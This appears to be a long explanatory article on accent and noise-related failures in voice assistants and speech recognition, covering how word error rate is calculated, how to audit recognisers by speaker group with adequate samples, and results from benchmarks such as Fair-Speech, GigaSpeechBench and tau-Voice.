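# Why voice assistants fail for some accents and recording conditions, and what reduces the failures

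## How a voice assistant hears and how its errors are counted

A voice assistant is a system that takes spoken requests and answers or acts on them. Examples include smart speakers, the assistants in phones and cars, and the automated agents that take calls for banks or clinics. Most of them rely at some point on automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns recorded speech into text (the "recogniser"). Recognisers have become very good, but not for every speaker or setting. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Speech and Language Processing* that speech is easier to recognise in a quiet room than on a noisy street, and easier when the speaker uses the variety of the language on which developers trained the system. Someone who speaks another variety, or who speaks from a kitchen with the fan on, may get a much worse product than other customers who paid the same price.

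The cascade is the easiest design to follow. A recogniser transcribes the speech, and a language model then acts on the transcript. Suppose a cook wakes the smart speaker on the counter and says "set a timer for fifteen minutes".

### One request, stage by stage

A voice assistant must first detect its wake word, the phrase that opens an exchange. Apple says that its assistant Siri does this in stages. A low-power detector runs on the microphone signal all the time and discards whatever does not resemble the phrase. A larger model then checks what is left, and on personal devices another model compares the voice with sample phrases that the owner recorded at set-up. The device can fail to wake when the owner says the phrase (a false reject), or it can wake when nobody said it (a false accept). Apple lists "seriously" and "cereal" among the words that sound close enough to "Siri" to cause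 trouble. Developers set a threshold for detection. According to a 2018 article from Apple, a higher threshold gives fewer false accepts but more false rejects, and false rejects tend to be more common in noisy places such as a moving car. False rejects leave no transcript, so a team that scores only transcripts will miss them. Phone agents don't need a wake word because the call itself opens the exchange.

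Endpointing is the decision that the user has finished speaking. The simplest rule waits for a stretch of silence, which is 500 milliseconds in the example settings of OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice activity detection (VAD)*. If a cook says "set a timer for", pauses to check the recipe, then says "fifteen minutes", half a second of silence is enough to cut the request in two. *Improving endpoint detection in end-to-end streaming ASR for conversational speech* (C, Durai and colleagues, 2025) notes that an early endpoint returns an incomplete transcript, while a late one makes the assistant feel slow. A longer wait reduces early endpoints but delays every reply. OpenAI also offers a mode that estimates from the words whether the sentence is complete and waits longer after a phrase that trails off. Background sound complicates the silence rule, because the signal never goes quiet with a television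 on. Developers can raise the loudness at which the system counts sound as speech, but it may then miss a soft voice.

The recogniser works on short slices of sound. OpenAI's Whisper, for example, takes a 25-millisecond slice every 10 milliseconds. A neural network converts the sequence of slices into letters or pieces of words, using both the sounds and the patterns of language in its training data. It can drop a word, add one or write a wrong one, and the wrong one is often a real word that fits the sentence. It may write "fifty" for "fifteen", since the two differ mainly in their stress and the final "n". Many cascades pass on only the best-scoring transcript, so they lose "fifteen" even if it came a close second. *Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), describes some older dialogue systems that did pass on the alternatives.

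A language model receives the transcript and infers what the user wants. It can correct some transcription errors, such as "set a time for fifteen minutes", where the user clearly wants a timer. But if the recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the model has no sign of an error, because "set a timer for fifty minutes" is a sensible request. *Speech-to-Retrieval (S2R)* (Variani and Riley, 2025) gives a similar example from web search. The recogniser transcribes "the Scream painting" as "screen painting", and the search engine returns pages about screen-painting techniques instead of Munch's work. The paper calls this error propagation, meaning that an early mistake passes to a later stage that usually cannot correct it. The language model can also misinterpret a correct transcript, for instance by setting an alarm for a quarter past the hour instead of a fifteen-minute timer.

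The assistant acts by issuing a tool call, a structured command such as a database query or an order. In the timer example, the call would set 900 seconds, or 3,000 seconds if the transcript contained "fifty" instead of "fifteen". *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) starts from the observation that a small transcription error may leave the call unchanged or alter its intent or its arguments (the values it carries). A well-formed call can still fail. Xu and colleagues mention calls that nobody authorised, calls that the outside service rejects, and calls that run without producing the intended result. In a household with several people, the assistant may also carry out a request on behalf of the wrong person.

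Finally, a speech synthesiser reads out the reply, and it too can get a detail wrong. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, singles out names, dates, amounts and reference codes for careful checking, because of errors such as "$115" spoken in place of "$150". If the voice wrongly announces fifty minutes, the cook will cancel a correct timer. If it only announces "timer set", the cook won't notice a wrong duration until the food has burned. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, another guide for developers, advises anyone testing a booking assistant to listen to the confirmation and to check that the correct appointment was saved.

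### Models that do without the transcript

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and answers in audio without depending on a separate transcript. It can therefore keep cues that a plain transcript loses, such as tone of voice, hesitation and two people talking at once, although Xu and colleagues caution that a model that keeps these cues may still use them incorrectly. Google's voice search applies part of the same idea. One network turns the spoken query into a vector, a long list of numbers, and another does the same for documents. The system then retrieves documents whose vectors are close to the query's, without first having to transcribe a word as either "scream" or "screen".

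Errors are harder to trace in a single model than in a cascade. In a cascade, developers can open the transcript, see the misheard "fifty" and blame the recogniser, whereas with a single model they see only a wrong tool call. If the product also displays a transcript, that text may come from a separate recogniser with its own errors, and scoring it would not measure what the model acted on.

Other stages change little. The assistant still has to determine when the user has finished speaking, and OpenAI turns on silence-based endpointing by default for speech-to-speech sessions. OpenAI's GPT-Live is a hybrid that can listen while it speaks but hands reasoning and tool calls to a separate model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) argues that some models that accept audio still behave much like a recogniser followed by a language model, so misheard words may still matter in a product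 labelled "speech-to-speech".

### Describing the speaker and the room

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language that a group shares, and every speaker has one. In *Everyone Has an Accent*, a New York Times opinion piece, Rey Agudo (2018) observes that people who say someone "has an accent" generally mean a non-native or so-called nonstandard one. Testing that adopts this usage treats one group's pronunciation as unaccented and everyone else's as a deviation from it.

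A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar and vocabulary as well as pronunciation. For example, a bread roll may be called a "bread-cake" in Yorkshire, according to the University of Sheffield's *Dialectology* page. Distinguishing accent from dialect helps in finding faults, because an unfamiliar accent can lead the recogniser to write the wrong word, while a dialect word can cause a failure even when the recogniser writes it correctly. A bakery's ordering agent, for instance, might find no "bread-cake" on the menu.

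A first-language speaker has used the language since early childhood, and a second-language speaker learned it later, after another language. People who grow up with two languages are first-language speakers of both. Both groups include many accents. First-language English speakers from Glasgow and Texas sound different, and two second-language speakers from the same town can also sound quite different if one has used English at work for twenty years.

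For the recording conditions, two quantities do most of the work. Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the strength of the speech relative to the background, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀ (power of the speech / power of the noise)

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, speech and noise are equally strong. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 20 dB it has a hundred times the power, and at negative values the noise is stronger. Speech is harder to recognize when the SNR is lower. The SNR can fall even if the noise stays the same, because speech weakens on its way to the microphone, as *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020) explains. Taking a step back from the device is often enough to lower it.

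Reverberation is the reflection of sound from walls and other surfaces, which smears each sound into the next. A room's reverberation time is how long sound at the microphone takes to fall by 60 dB, to a millionth of its power, after the source stops. *Single Channel Blind Dereverberation of Speech Signals* (2025) puts typical homes and offices between 200 and 1,000 milliseconds. A syllable lasts very roughly 200 milliseconds, so in an echoing kitchen one word is still sounding when the next arrives. According to *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark for speech recorded at a distance, reverberation blurs the cues that distinguish one speech sound from another, while noise covers the weak consonants. Talking louder helps against the noise of a fan but does little against echoes, because they get louder too.

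### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate (WER). A person first writes down what the speaker said. A program then lines up the recogniser's transcript with this reference in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and counts three kinds of error: substitutions (a wrong word), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an added word).

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

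The cook's request has six words. Two possible transcripts score as follows.

| Transcript | Errors | WER | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| set a timer for fifty minutes | "fifty" for "fifteen" | 1/6, or 17% | Timer runs for 50 minutes; the task fails |
| uh set timer for fifteen minutes | "uh" added, "a" missing | 2/6, or 33% | Timer runs for 15 minutes; the task succeeds |

Word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight, so an "a" counts as much as the number on which the whole request depends. A transcript with twice the WER of another can therefore be the one that gets the request right. In an example from *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), shortening "Um, let's maybe just open the window?" to "Let's open the window?" gives a WER of 42.9% but keeps the meaning, whereas garbling the one product name in another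 sentence gives a WER of 16.7% and ruins the meaning. A measure that gave more weight to content words would help, but Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers have found it hard to agree on one that suits every use of automatic speech recognition. The alternative is to measure task success, the share of requests after which the assistant has done what the user asked, which requires testing the whole assistant.

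The scoring rules can also change the error rate. Evaluators commonly normalise both texts before comparing them, by removing or standardising fillers such as "uh", treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same, and putting numbers in one format. If the rules remove "uh", the error rate of the transcript that began with it drops from 2/6 to 1/6, and the two rows of the table tie at 17%. Without a rule for numbers, writing "15" where the reference has "fifteen" counts as an error even though the recogniser got the word right. Two vendors' error rates are therefore comparable only if both were measured with the same rules and on the same recordings.

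WER can also exceed 100%, because the recogniser can insert words the user didn't say. If a user says only "stop" and the recogniser writes "don't stop that", the two inserted words give a WER of 200%.

Many requests can contain errors even when the word error rate (WER) is low. If errors occurred independently, a WER of 5% would put at least one error in 26% of six-word requests (1 − 0.95⁶), and a WER of 10% would do so in 47%. Real errors cluster, because one misrecognised word tends to cause errors in the words around it. The true shares are therefore lower, but still likely to be well above the WER. Whether an error matters depends on which words it affects.

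### Gaps and averages

The accent gap is the difference in error rate or task success between two accent groups, given in percentage points unless labelled otherwise. If a recogniser has a WER of 5% for one group and 10% for another, the absolute gap is 5 percentage points. In relative terms, the second group gets twice as many errors for the same amount of speech.

The choice between absolute and relative gaps can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an update cuts one group's error rate from 10% to 2% and another's from 20% to 6%. The absolute gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, but the second group goes from having twice the first group's error rate to three times. Both groups are better off, and it is true both that the absolute gap narrowed and that the relative gap widened. Reporting accuracy instead of errors makes the relative gap harder to see, because 95% and 90% of words correct look similar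 even though the second error rate is twice the first. It is safest to ask for each group's error rate and calculate the gap from those.

Many headline figures do not separate groups of speakers, which is the central problem with judging an assistant by its average. In a test where 95 of every 100 words come from speakers with a WER of 5% and the other five come from speakers with a WER of 40%, the overall WER is 6.75%. That looks respectable, but the recogniser gets two words in five wrong for the smaller group, and the product barely works for them. The average is also a poor guide to what to fix. Halving the smaller group's WER to 20% lowers the overall figure by one percentage point, while cutting the larger group's from 5% to 4% lowers it by 0.95 points. A team that watches only the average therefore has almost no reason to prefer the change that would make the assistant usable for people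 it currently fails.

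## Measuring recognition errors for each group of speakers

An audit measures a recogniser's error rate for each group of speakers by recording people from each group, running the recordings through the recogniser and comparing the results. Published audits often contradict each other. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, cite some studies in which women get worse transcripts than men, some with the opposite result, and others in which the result depends on the subgroup. Most studies find more errors for non-native speakers, but some find fewer. Different recognisers tend to do badly on the same groups, so Herron and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers ran and analysed their tests.

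### Choosing groups and finding speakers

The groups should reflect who will use the product. A Glasgow housing association buying a phone agent needs to test it with Scottish speakers, and with speakers of the other languages its tenants grew up with, more than it needs to sample English accents from around the world. Broad labels can hide large differences. Herron and colleagues point to the "Asian" category in a dataset from the audio company Sonos, which includes people from both South and East Asia, so the category's average error rate may not describe either group. But every split leaves fewer speakers in each group, and a team with a fixed budget usually learns more from four large groups than from twelve small ones.

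Someone also has to decide which accent each speaker has. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes Fair-Speech, a set of voice commands that Meta collected from 593 paid speakers in the United States, who described their own ethnicity, first language and other characteristics. Speakers know things that a listener can only guess, such as which language they learned first. But they don't all use labels in the same way, and one person may call their accent "Scottish" while a neighbour with the same accent calls it "British".

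Other researchers assign the labels. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took speech from YouTube and inferred accents from channel descriptions, titles, comments and similar clues. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), from the voice-AI company Hume AI, used Google's Gemini model to label the clips and human raters to check the labels. Assigned labels are easy to collect and fairly uniform, but they can distort the sample. If labellers miss people with mild accents, the group looks harder to recognise than it is. A reasonable compromise is to ask speakers where they grew up, which languages they learned and when, and how they would describe their accent, and to fix the rules for grouping them before anyone sees an error rate.

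The groups being compared also need to be similar in their other characteristics. On Fair-Speech, the large-v2 version of OpenAI's Whisper had a WER of 7.91% for men and 3.86% for women, but the men in the dataset were far more likely than the women to be Black, and Whisper's WER was 9.52% for Black speakers against 3.96% for white speakers. Herron and colleagues reanalysed the dataset with three recognisers, comparing only speakers who matched on every other recorded characteristic. The overall differences by gender and age disappeared, while the higher error rate for Black speakers remained.

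The reanalysis by Herron and colleagues also helps explain why Whisper unexpectedly made more errors for people whose first language was English (6.11%) than for everyone else (3.78%). When they separated the first-language speakers by ethnicity, only the Black speakers had clearly worse results. A team that relied only on the first table might have spent its budget collecting more male voices.

### Matching the words and the recordings

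The simplest way to compare accents is to have everyone read the same text. *Assessing Smartphone Speech Recognition Across Diverse English Accents* (Soria, Nodari and Calamai, 2025) tested Siri's dictation with recordings of speakers reading the same 74-word passage, so differences in vocabulary could not affect the scores. But reading aloud is unlike talking to an assistant. Veliche and colleagues note that readers pause in different places and may mispronounce unfamiliar names. A script also removes the dialect words and grammar that people would use in a real request.

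For Fair-Speech, Meta gave people a situation, such as wanting to search for a song, and let them choose their own words. The resulting requests are closer to real use, but they make the groups harder to compare. If one group asks for more obscure songs, its error rate will go up for a reason unrelated to accent. An audit can include both a few fixed commands that everyone reads, to isolate pronunciation, and some free requests, to estimate what users would experience.

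The conclusions a dataset can support depend on how it was made. According to Veliche and colleagues, who built Fair-Speech, the speakers made up their own commands, so differences in wording could explain part of a gap in WER between groups. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) instead describes Fair-Speech as a set in which all speakers read the same sentences, and therefore attributes any difference in WER to the sound or the model.

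Ideally, every group also records on the same phone, at the same distance and in similar rooms. Where that is impossible, auditors can measure the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and exclude the worst recordings, as Herron and colleagues did with everything below 10 dB. This gives a cleaner comparison of accents, but it can also remove some of the failures the audit should measure. Herron and colleagues mention that low-income speakers in Fair-Speech were more likely to have such recording problems, and those speakers would presumably use a voice assistant on the same phones and in the same rooms. Auditors can therefore report the results both with and without the noisy recordings.

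### Transcribing and scoring

Human transcribers then write the reference for each recording, and their mistakes count against the recogniser. Meta had outside transcribers work on each Fair-Speech recording until three versions agreed, and its own linguists settled the 10% that never reached agreement. A final check of 200 random recordings found an error rate of 1.47% in the references. Whisper's WER for several groups was only about 4%, so faulty references could account for a noticeable share of its apparent errors. If the transcribers know one accent less well than the others, they will make more mistakes in that group's references, which may create a gap between groups or hide one. At least one transcriber for each group should know how its members speak.

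Normalisation can also favour one group. If the reference has "gonna" and the recogniser writes "going to", a program without a rule that treats the two as equivalent counts two errors, a substitution and an insertion. Speakers who use more informal forms then look harder to recognise than they are. The rules should cover the forms that each group uses, and the auditors should settle them before comparing the groups.

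The next step is to calculate a WER for each speaker and average the rates within the group, because pooling all the words gives more weight to people who record more. Suppose nine speakers record 100 words each with a WER of 5%, and a tenth records 900 words with a WER of 30%. The pooled WER is 17.5%, although the system worked well for nine of the ten people. The average of the ten speakers' rates is 7.5%.

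Speakers with extreme error rates are harder to handle. Herron and colleagues found that some speakers in Fair-Speech had an average WER above 100%, and they excluded anyone more than three standard deviations from the mean. That makes sense if a microphone failed, but if the recogniser cannot transcribe the person's speech, excluding them hides the kind of failure the audit is meant to find. Listening to the recordings will usually show which happened.

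### Working out how many speakers are enough

People with the same accent still differ. Some speak clearly and others mumble, and a small sample may by chance contain more of one kind. If both groups have the same number of speakers and a similar spread, the 95% margin of error on the gap is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × spread between speakers × √(2 / speakers per group)

The spread is the standard deviation of the speakers' error rates. If it is 8 percentage points and each group has 23 speakers, the margin is 1.96 × 8 × √(2/23), or about ±4.6 points. If such an audit finds a gap of 4 points, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to more than 8 points. The last column of this table gives the gap that an audit of each size would have an 80% chance of detecting.

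| Speakers per group | Margin of error on the gap | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±15.7 points | 22.4 points |
| 5 | ±9.9 points | 14.2 points |
| 23 | ±4.6 points | 6.6 points |
| 50 | ±3.1 points | 4.5 points |
| 100 | ±2.2 points | 3.2 points |

Recording more sentences from the same people barely narrows the margin of error. If the WER is around 10% and each of the 23 speakers records 20 six-word commands, the slight noise in each person's rate raises the margin to about ±4.9 points (treating errors as independent). Ten times as many commands would reduce it to just under ±4.7. More recording could not bring it below ±4.6, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which 23 people took part. Halving the margin would take four times as many speakers.

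It is a mistake to treat every word or sentence as a separate piece of evidence. With 23 speakers and 100 commands each, a group has 13,800 words, and a calculation that ignored which speaker said each word would give a margin of error that is too narrow, about ±0.7 points. The Siri study has a milder version of this problem. Soria and colleagues produced 594 transcriptions by running each recording three times through each of nine regional settings, but they had only two speakers for each of eleven accents. The transcriptions are enough to compare Siri's settings on those 22 voices, but two speakers per accent are far too few to rank the accents.

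A team planning an audit can reverse the calculation to find how many speakers it needs to detect a gap of a given size. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, it needs about 15.7 × (spread / gap)² speakers per group. Herron and colleagues take a spread of 15 points and a gap of 10 as typical values and arrive at about 35. With a spread of 8 points, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 40 speakers per group, and a 2-point gap about 250. The main uncertainty is the spread, which nobody knows in advance. If it turned out to be 15 points instead of 8, the margin of error on the gap with 23 speakers per group would be ±8.7 points. A pilot with about ten people per group gives a first estimate of the spread.

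The bootstrap is a convenient way to calculate the margin of error. A program draws speakers at random from each group, with repeats allowed, recalculates the gap, and does this thousands of times. It must draw whole speakers rather than individual sentences. The middle 95% of the results is the interval to report. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), a study of recognisers that write speech sounds instead of words, combines averages per speaker with bootstrap intervals and tests each pair of groups for differences. In one dataset, one recogniser had its highest error rate among speakers aged 45 to 59, but that group had only five people and none of the differences between age groups was significant.

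Veliche and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression, a statistical model that gives each speaker their own baseline before comparing the groups. With one of Meta's own recognisers, the pooled WER was almost the same for people whose first language was English (4.66%) and for everyone else (4.71%), but the regression estimated that the rate for everyone else was 18% lower, with an interval from 6% to 29%. A few people with very high error rates could produce this pattern, since they affect a pooled average more than they affect the regression.

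Testing many pairs of groups also produces false alarms. Fair-Speech has seven ethnic groups, which make 21 pairs. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about one pair would look significant by chance even if the recogniser were equally accurate for every group. It is better to choose in advance the two or three comparisons that matter, and to treat any other differences as tentative until they are tested with new speakers.

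### Five commercial recognisers in 2020

In the best-known audit, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The Black speakers used the dialect African American Vernacular English (AAVE) to varying degrees. They lived in Washington, DC, in Rochester, New York, and in Princeville, a small town in North Carolina. The white speakers lived in Sacramento and rural Humboldt County, California. Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched the two groups' snippets by speaker age, speaker gender and snippet length. This left 2,141 snippets from each group and 19.8 hours of speech in all. They removed fillers and standardised spellings such as "gonna" before scoring.

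The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Every system had a large gap, from 27% against 15% for Microsoft to 45% against 23% for Apple. Black men had the highest rate, at 41%. If a WER above 50% makes a transcript unusable, 23% of the transcripts of Black speakers were unusable, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers.

The published standard errors are half a percentage point or less, but they appear to be calculated as if each snippet were independent. Treating each speaker as one independent observation instead, and using the 15-point spread from Herron and colleagues, gives a margin of roughly ±6 points. A 16-point gap is still much larger than that margin.

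Koenecke and colleagues then tested whether the words or the pronunciation caused the errors. They compared 206 pairs of recordings in which a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age said the same short phrase, such as "and my mother was a". The error rates for Black speakers were still about twice as high: 13% against 7% for Microsoft and 28% against 12% for Apple. Gaps in the recognisers' vocabulary did not explain the difference either, because 98 to 99% of the words each group used appeared somewhere in the recognisers' output. These results suggest that pronunciation and rhythm were responsible, but measuring their effects would take a closer phonetic analysis.

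For another test, a linguist counted the AAVE features in 150 snippets and divided by the number of words, a measure called dialect density. The 13-word sentence "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name" has three features of pronunciation and two of grammar, so its density is 5/13, or 0.38. Snippets with a higher density tended to have more errors, and the three towns followed the same order:

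| Place | Average dialect density | Median WER |
|---|---|---|
| Rochester | 0.047 | 20% |
| Washington, DC | 0.088 | 31% |
| Princeville | 0.19 | 38% |

Rochester's error rate was close to those of the white speakers in Sacramento (18%) and Humboldt (15%). An audit that reported error rates only by race would have missed this. However, the sample included only 13 speakers from Rochester, so the city's rate could easily be due to chance.

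The main weakness is that the two groups came from separate collections, recorded by different people in different regions. Comparing identical phrases controls for the words but not for the microphones or regional accents. Princeville, which had the most errors, was also the only place where the interviewers had used cassette tape, in 2004. Poor sound may have added to its error rate, but it can't explain the result in Washington, where the recordings were digital. The finding is convincing for the systems of that time, but it doesn't show how today's products perform.

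### Whether newer recognisers have closed the gap

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight datasets that the recognisers' developers had not used in their own evaluations. In each dataset, they compared a standard accent, usually mainstream US English, with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. Averaged over the 16 recognisers, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

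The gap shrank significantly with release date in only two of the eight datasets. In one of them, even the system that did best for Vietnamese speakers had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which covers Britain and Ireland, the gap widened again over the latest releases and ended at its average for the whole period. The gap could also have shrunk slowly in the other six datasets without being detected, because with 16 systems a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to count as significant.

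The gaps may also be overstated, because they are worst cases by design and some of the groups are tiny. According to an appendix to an earlier version of the paper by Metzger and colleagues, one collection has four speakers for each accent, and another has 102 second-language speakers from 21 language backgrounds, or about five for each. Choosing the worst of 21 small groups tends to pick one whose few members happened to be hard to recognise, which exaggerates its gap. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 26 points, but a repeat with new speakers might well find a smaller one. The Irish results are also hard to compare with those for the other British accents, because all the Irish recordings are of men, while half of the others are of women.

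Metzger and colleagues' measure of degradation between systems isn't evidence that companies' own updates harm speakers with minority accents. They report that recognition of these accents can get much worse "between generations of systems", by as much as 65 points of WER. But they count a degradation whenever a later system does worse than an earlier one, even if different organisations built them. The 65-point increase is from OpenAI's Whisper to MMS, a Meta model designed to cover more than a thousand languages. All eight examples of degradation in the appendix to the paper's earlier version also compare systems from different organisations. The measure is still relevant to someone switching vendors.

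On average, recognition worsened more for the minority accent than for the standard one in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in six. Part of this difference may come from the groups' different starting error rates. If a weaker system doubles everyone's errors, a 5% error rate rises by 5 percentage points, while a 20% rate rises by 20.

The paper also reports gaps of 20 points for spontaneous speech, even with some of the latest systems. Only one of the eight datasets is unscripted, and it had no speaker of standard US English, so one author recorded a single sample as the baseline. A gap measured against one person could be far too large or too small.

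The study gives no reason to expect that a newer or larger model will have a smaller accent gap, and developers often don't check for one. Only 12 of the 61 dataset evaluations in their technical reports took any account of accents. A buyer who changes recogniser should therefore repeat the audit, even if the new one has a better overall score.

### Results by accent in 2026

GigaSpeechBench has ten hours of mostly spontaneous speech for each of six English accents. Tu and colleagues tested 15 systems on it, and the WERs (%) of five of them give an idea of the range:

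| System | Chinese | Indian | Japanese | Filipino | Scottish | Singaporean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 17.4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 28.2 | 14.3 |
| Google Chirp 3 | 16.8 | 8.1 | 18.7 | 12.0 | 31.3 | 16.6 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 18.7 | 11.8 | 25.6 | 20.1 | 36.4 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 14.6 | 7.0 | 21.5 | 10.8 | 24.3 | 12.4 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 27.2 | 14.0 |

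Which system makes fewer errors can depend on the speaker's accent. Azure made four times as many errors as Chirp 3 on the same Indian English recordings, but slightly fewer on the Scottish ones. A company with customers in both Mumbai and Glasgow therefore needs to compare error rates for each accent, because an average would hide this difference.

Comparisons between the columns are less reliable. Scottish English, which is mostly a first-language accent, had the highest WER for 12 of the 15 systems. But the accents come from different videos with different topics and background noise, so some of the difference may not be due to pronunciation. The test also has no standard accent for comparison, so it doesn't measure an accent gap in the usual sense.

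Ayllon and colleagues compared native with non-native speakers and found WER gaps ranging from 2.15 percentage points for ElevenLabs Scribe to 8.04 for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. The ten best systems had WERs of 4.38 to 6.96% on native English and 6.58 to 12.96% on second-language varieties such as Indian and Nigerian English. The test used only ten clips for each of 23 accents, which is too few to show much about any single accent.

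The two benchmarks also rank Scribe differently. It came first on accents in the Hume AI test but did worse than the much older Whisper large-v3 on all six accents in GigaSpeechBench. The recordings differ, and the scoring rules may too. Neither ranking can replace testing the recogniser on the people who will use it.

Another reason to test with private recordings is that most of the 11 recognisers Ayllon and colleagues examined showed signs of being tuned to public test sets. When the researchers silenced a name or number in a well-known recording, for example, some systems still wrote the missing word. Others reproduced mistakes in the official transcripts instead of writing what the speaker had said.

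Even within one country, the accent that produces the most errors can depend on the recogniser. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) reports a test of recognisers for a British financial voice assistant, with southern English, Scottish, other British and non-British speakers. When Qwen3-ASR-1.7B processed the speech in chunks, the WER gap between its best and worst groups was 9.4 points, mainly because its WER for Scottish speakers was 22.2%. A base version of Nvidia's Nemotron had the same WER for Scottish and southern English speakers, 17.4%, and its highest was 19.7%, for the "other British" group. Cohere's recogniser had a gap of only 1.6 points and a lower overall WER than Nemotron, so a recogniser can have a small gap between groups without being less accurate overall.

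Differences between dialects can be much larger in other languages. Tu and colleagues tested Arabic from seven countries. The lowest WER that any system achieved was 13.8% for Syria, 37.1% for Egypt and 51.3% for Morocco. Nvidia's NeMo recogniser had the best score on the Arabic part of Common Voice, a widely used set of read speech, with a WER of 7.2%, but its WER on the Moroccan recordings was 73.7%. The change from reading to conversation accounts for some of the increase, but a buyer who relied on the Common Voice score would have badly underestimated the errors on Moroccan conversation.

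For Chinese, researchers usually count wrong characters instead of words, because written Chinese has no spaces between words. FunASR-Realtime, which had the lowest error rate on all six dialects in GigaSpeechBench, got 6.1% of characters wrong in Yue, the group that includes Cantonese, and 43.2% in Gan. Whisper large-v3 got 39.8% wrong in Yue and 73.3% in Wu. Some of these may not be real errors. Several of the dialects have no standard spelling, so a recogniser can write a word in a sensible way and still not match the reference transcript. For Min, the references are translations into Mandarin, so a system could be marked wrong for writing down exactly what the speaker said.

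## Testing whether the assistant completes the task

A transcript shows which words the recogniser produced, but not whether the assistant completed the task, such as setting a cook's timer to ring after fifteen minutes. Testers can check this by giving the assistant a task with a known correct result, changing one thing about the speech, such as the accent or the background noise, and comparing what the assistant does before and after the change. If the wording or difficulty of the task also changes, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the accent or the noise.

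### An early test with medicine names

In *Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?*, Palanica, Thommandram and colleagues (2019) recorded 46 people asking about the 50 most dispensed medicines in the United States, using both brand and generic names. They played the recordings to three assistants and counted how often each identified the medicine. Canadian speakers and speakers with other accents did not differ significantly in how correctly they pronounced the names.

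| Assistant | Canadian accents (34 people) | Other accents (12 people) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 53.0% | 41.7% | 11.3 points |
| Siri | 57.0% | 48.8% | 8.2 points |
| Google Assistant | 89.0% | 85.3% | 3.7 points |

Google Assistant's gap was not statistically significant, but with only 12 people in one group, the true gap could have been from zero to about 8 points. Some of Alexa's failures came from endpointing. Alexa sometimes started to answer while a speaker was still saying a long name, and a pause between syllables could turn "atorvastatin" into "a tour of staten".

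Palanica and Fossat (2021), in *Medication Name Comprehension of Intelligent Virtual Assistants*, played the same recordings to the assistants two years later. Alexa's average rose from 50.1% to 65.4% and Siri's from 54.9% to 76.7%, while Google Assistant's fell from 88.0% to 85.6%. Because the speech was identical, the changes must have come from the assistants or the devices they ran on. The accent gap no longer differed significantly between the assistants, but it may not have closed, since a similar gap in all three would give the same result.

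### Customer-service calls in τ-Voice

A medicine name is one item in a single request, but a phone agent has to handle a whole conversation, where an early mistake can block everything that follows. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) simulates 278 calls to a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. A language model plays the caller, working from a goal and a list of facts, and a speech synthesiser speaks its lines. After each call, a program checks whether the company's database is in the state it should be in. For some tasks, it also checks what the agent told the caller.

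In one retail task, a customer called Mei Patel wants to swap a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and correct a delivery address, but can't remember which email address is on the account. In a sample call, Google's agent first searched for an email address that the customer never gave. It found the account only after the customer spelled out a name and read out a postcode.

Ray and colleagues tested three speech-to-speech models released between December 2025 and February 2026, from Google, OpenAI and xAI. With clean audio and American voices, the models completed 31% to 51% of all tasks. With accents, noise and interruptions together, they completed 26% to 38%. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in writing, so most of the voice models' shortfall was present even with clean audio and American voices.

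To separate the causes, Ray and colleagues repeated the 114 retail tasks with one factor changed at a time:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

On average, accents lowered task completion by 10 points, turn-taking by 7 and noise by 4, but the models differed widely. With accented voices, Google's model completed one fewer task out of 114, whereas xAI's completed over a third fewer than it had with American voices. Noise lowered each model's score by 2 to 4 points before rounding.

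Some of these differences are too small to rely on. If the two conditions were independent samples of 114 tasks, the margin of error on a difference would be about ±12 points. Both conditions used the same tasks, which narrows the margin by an unknown amount. xAI's 18-point loss with accents is clearly larger than ±12 points, OpenAI's 11-point loss is borderline, and noise may have had no effect. The best clean score in retail was 71% in the first run but averaged 68% over two runs, so the second run was presumably near 65%. Repeating the same test may therefore have changed the score by more than the noise did.

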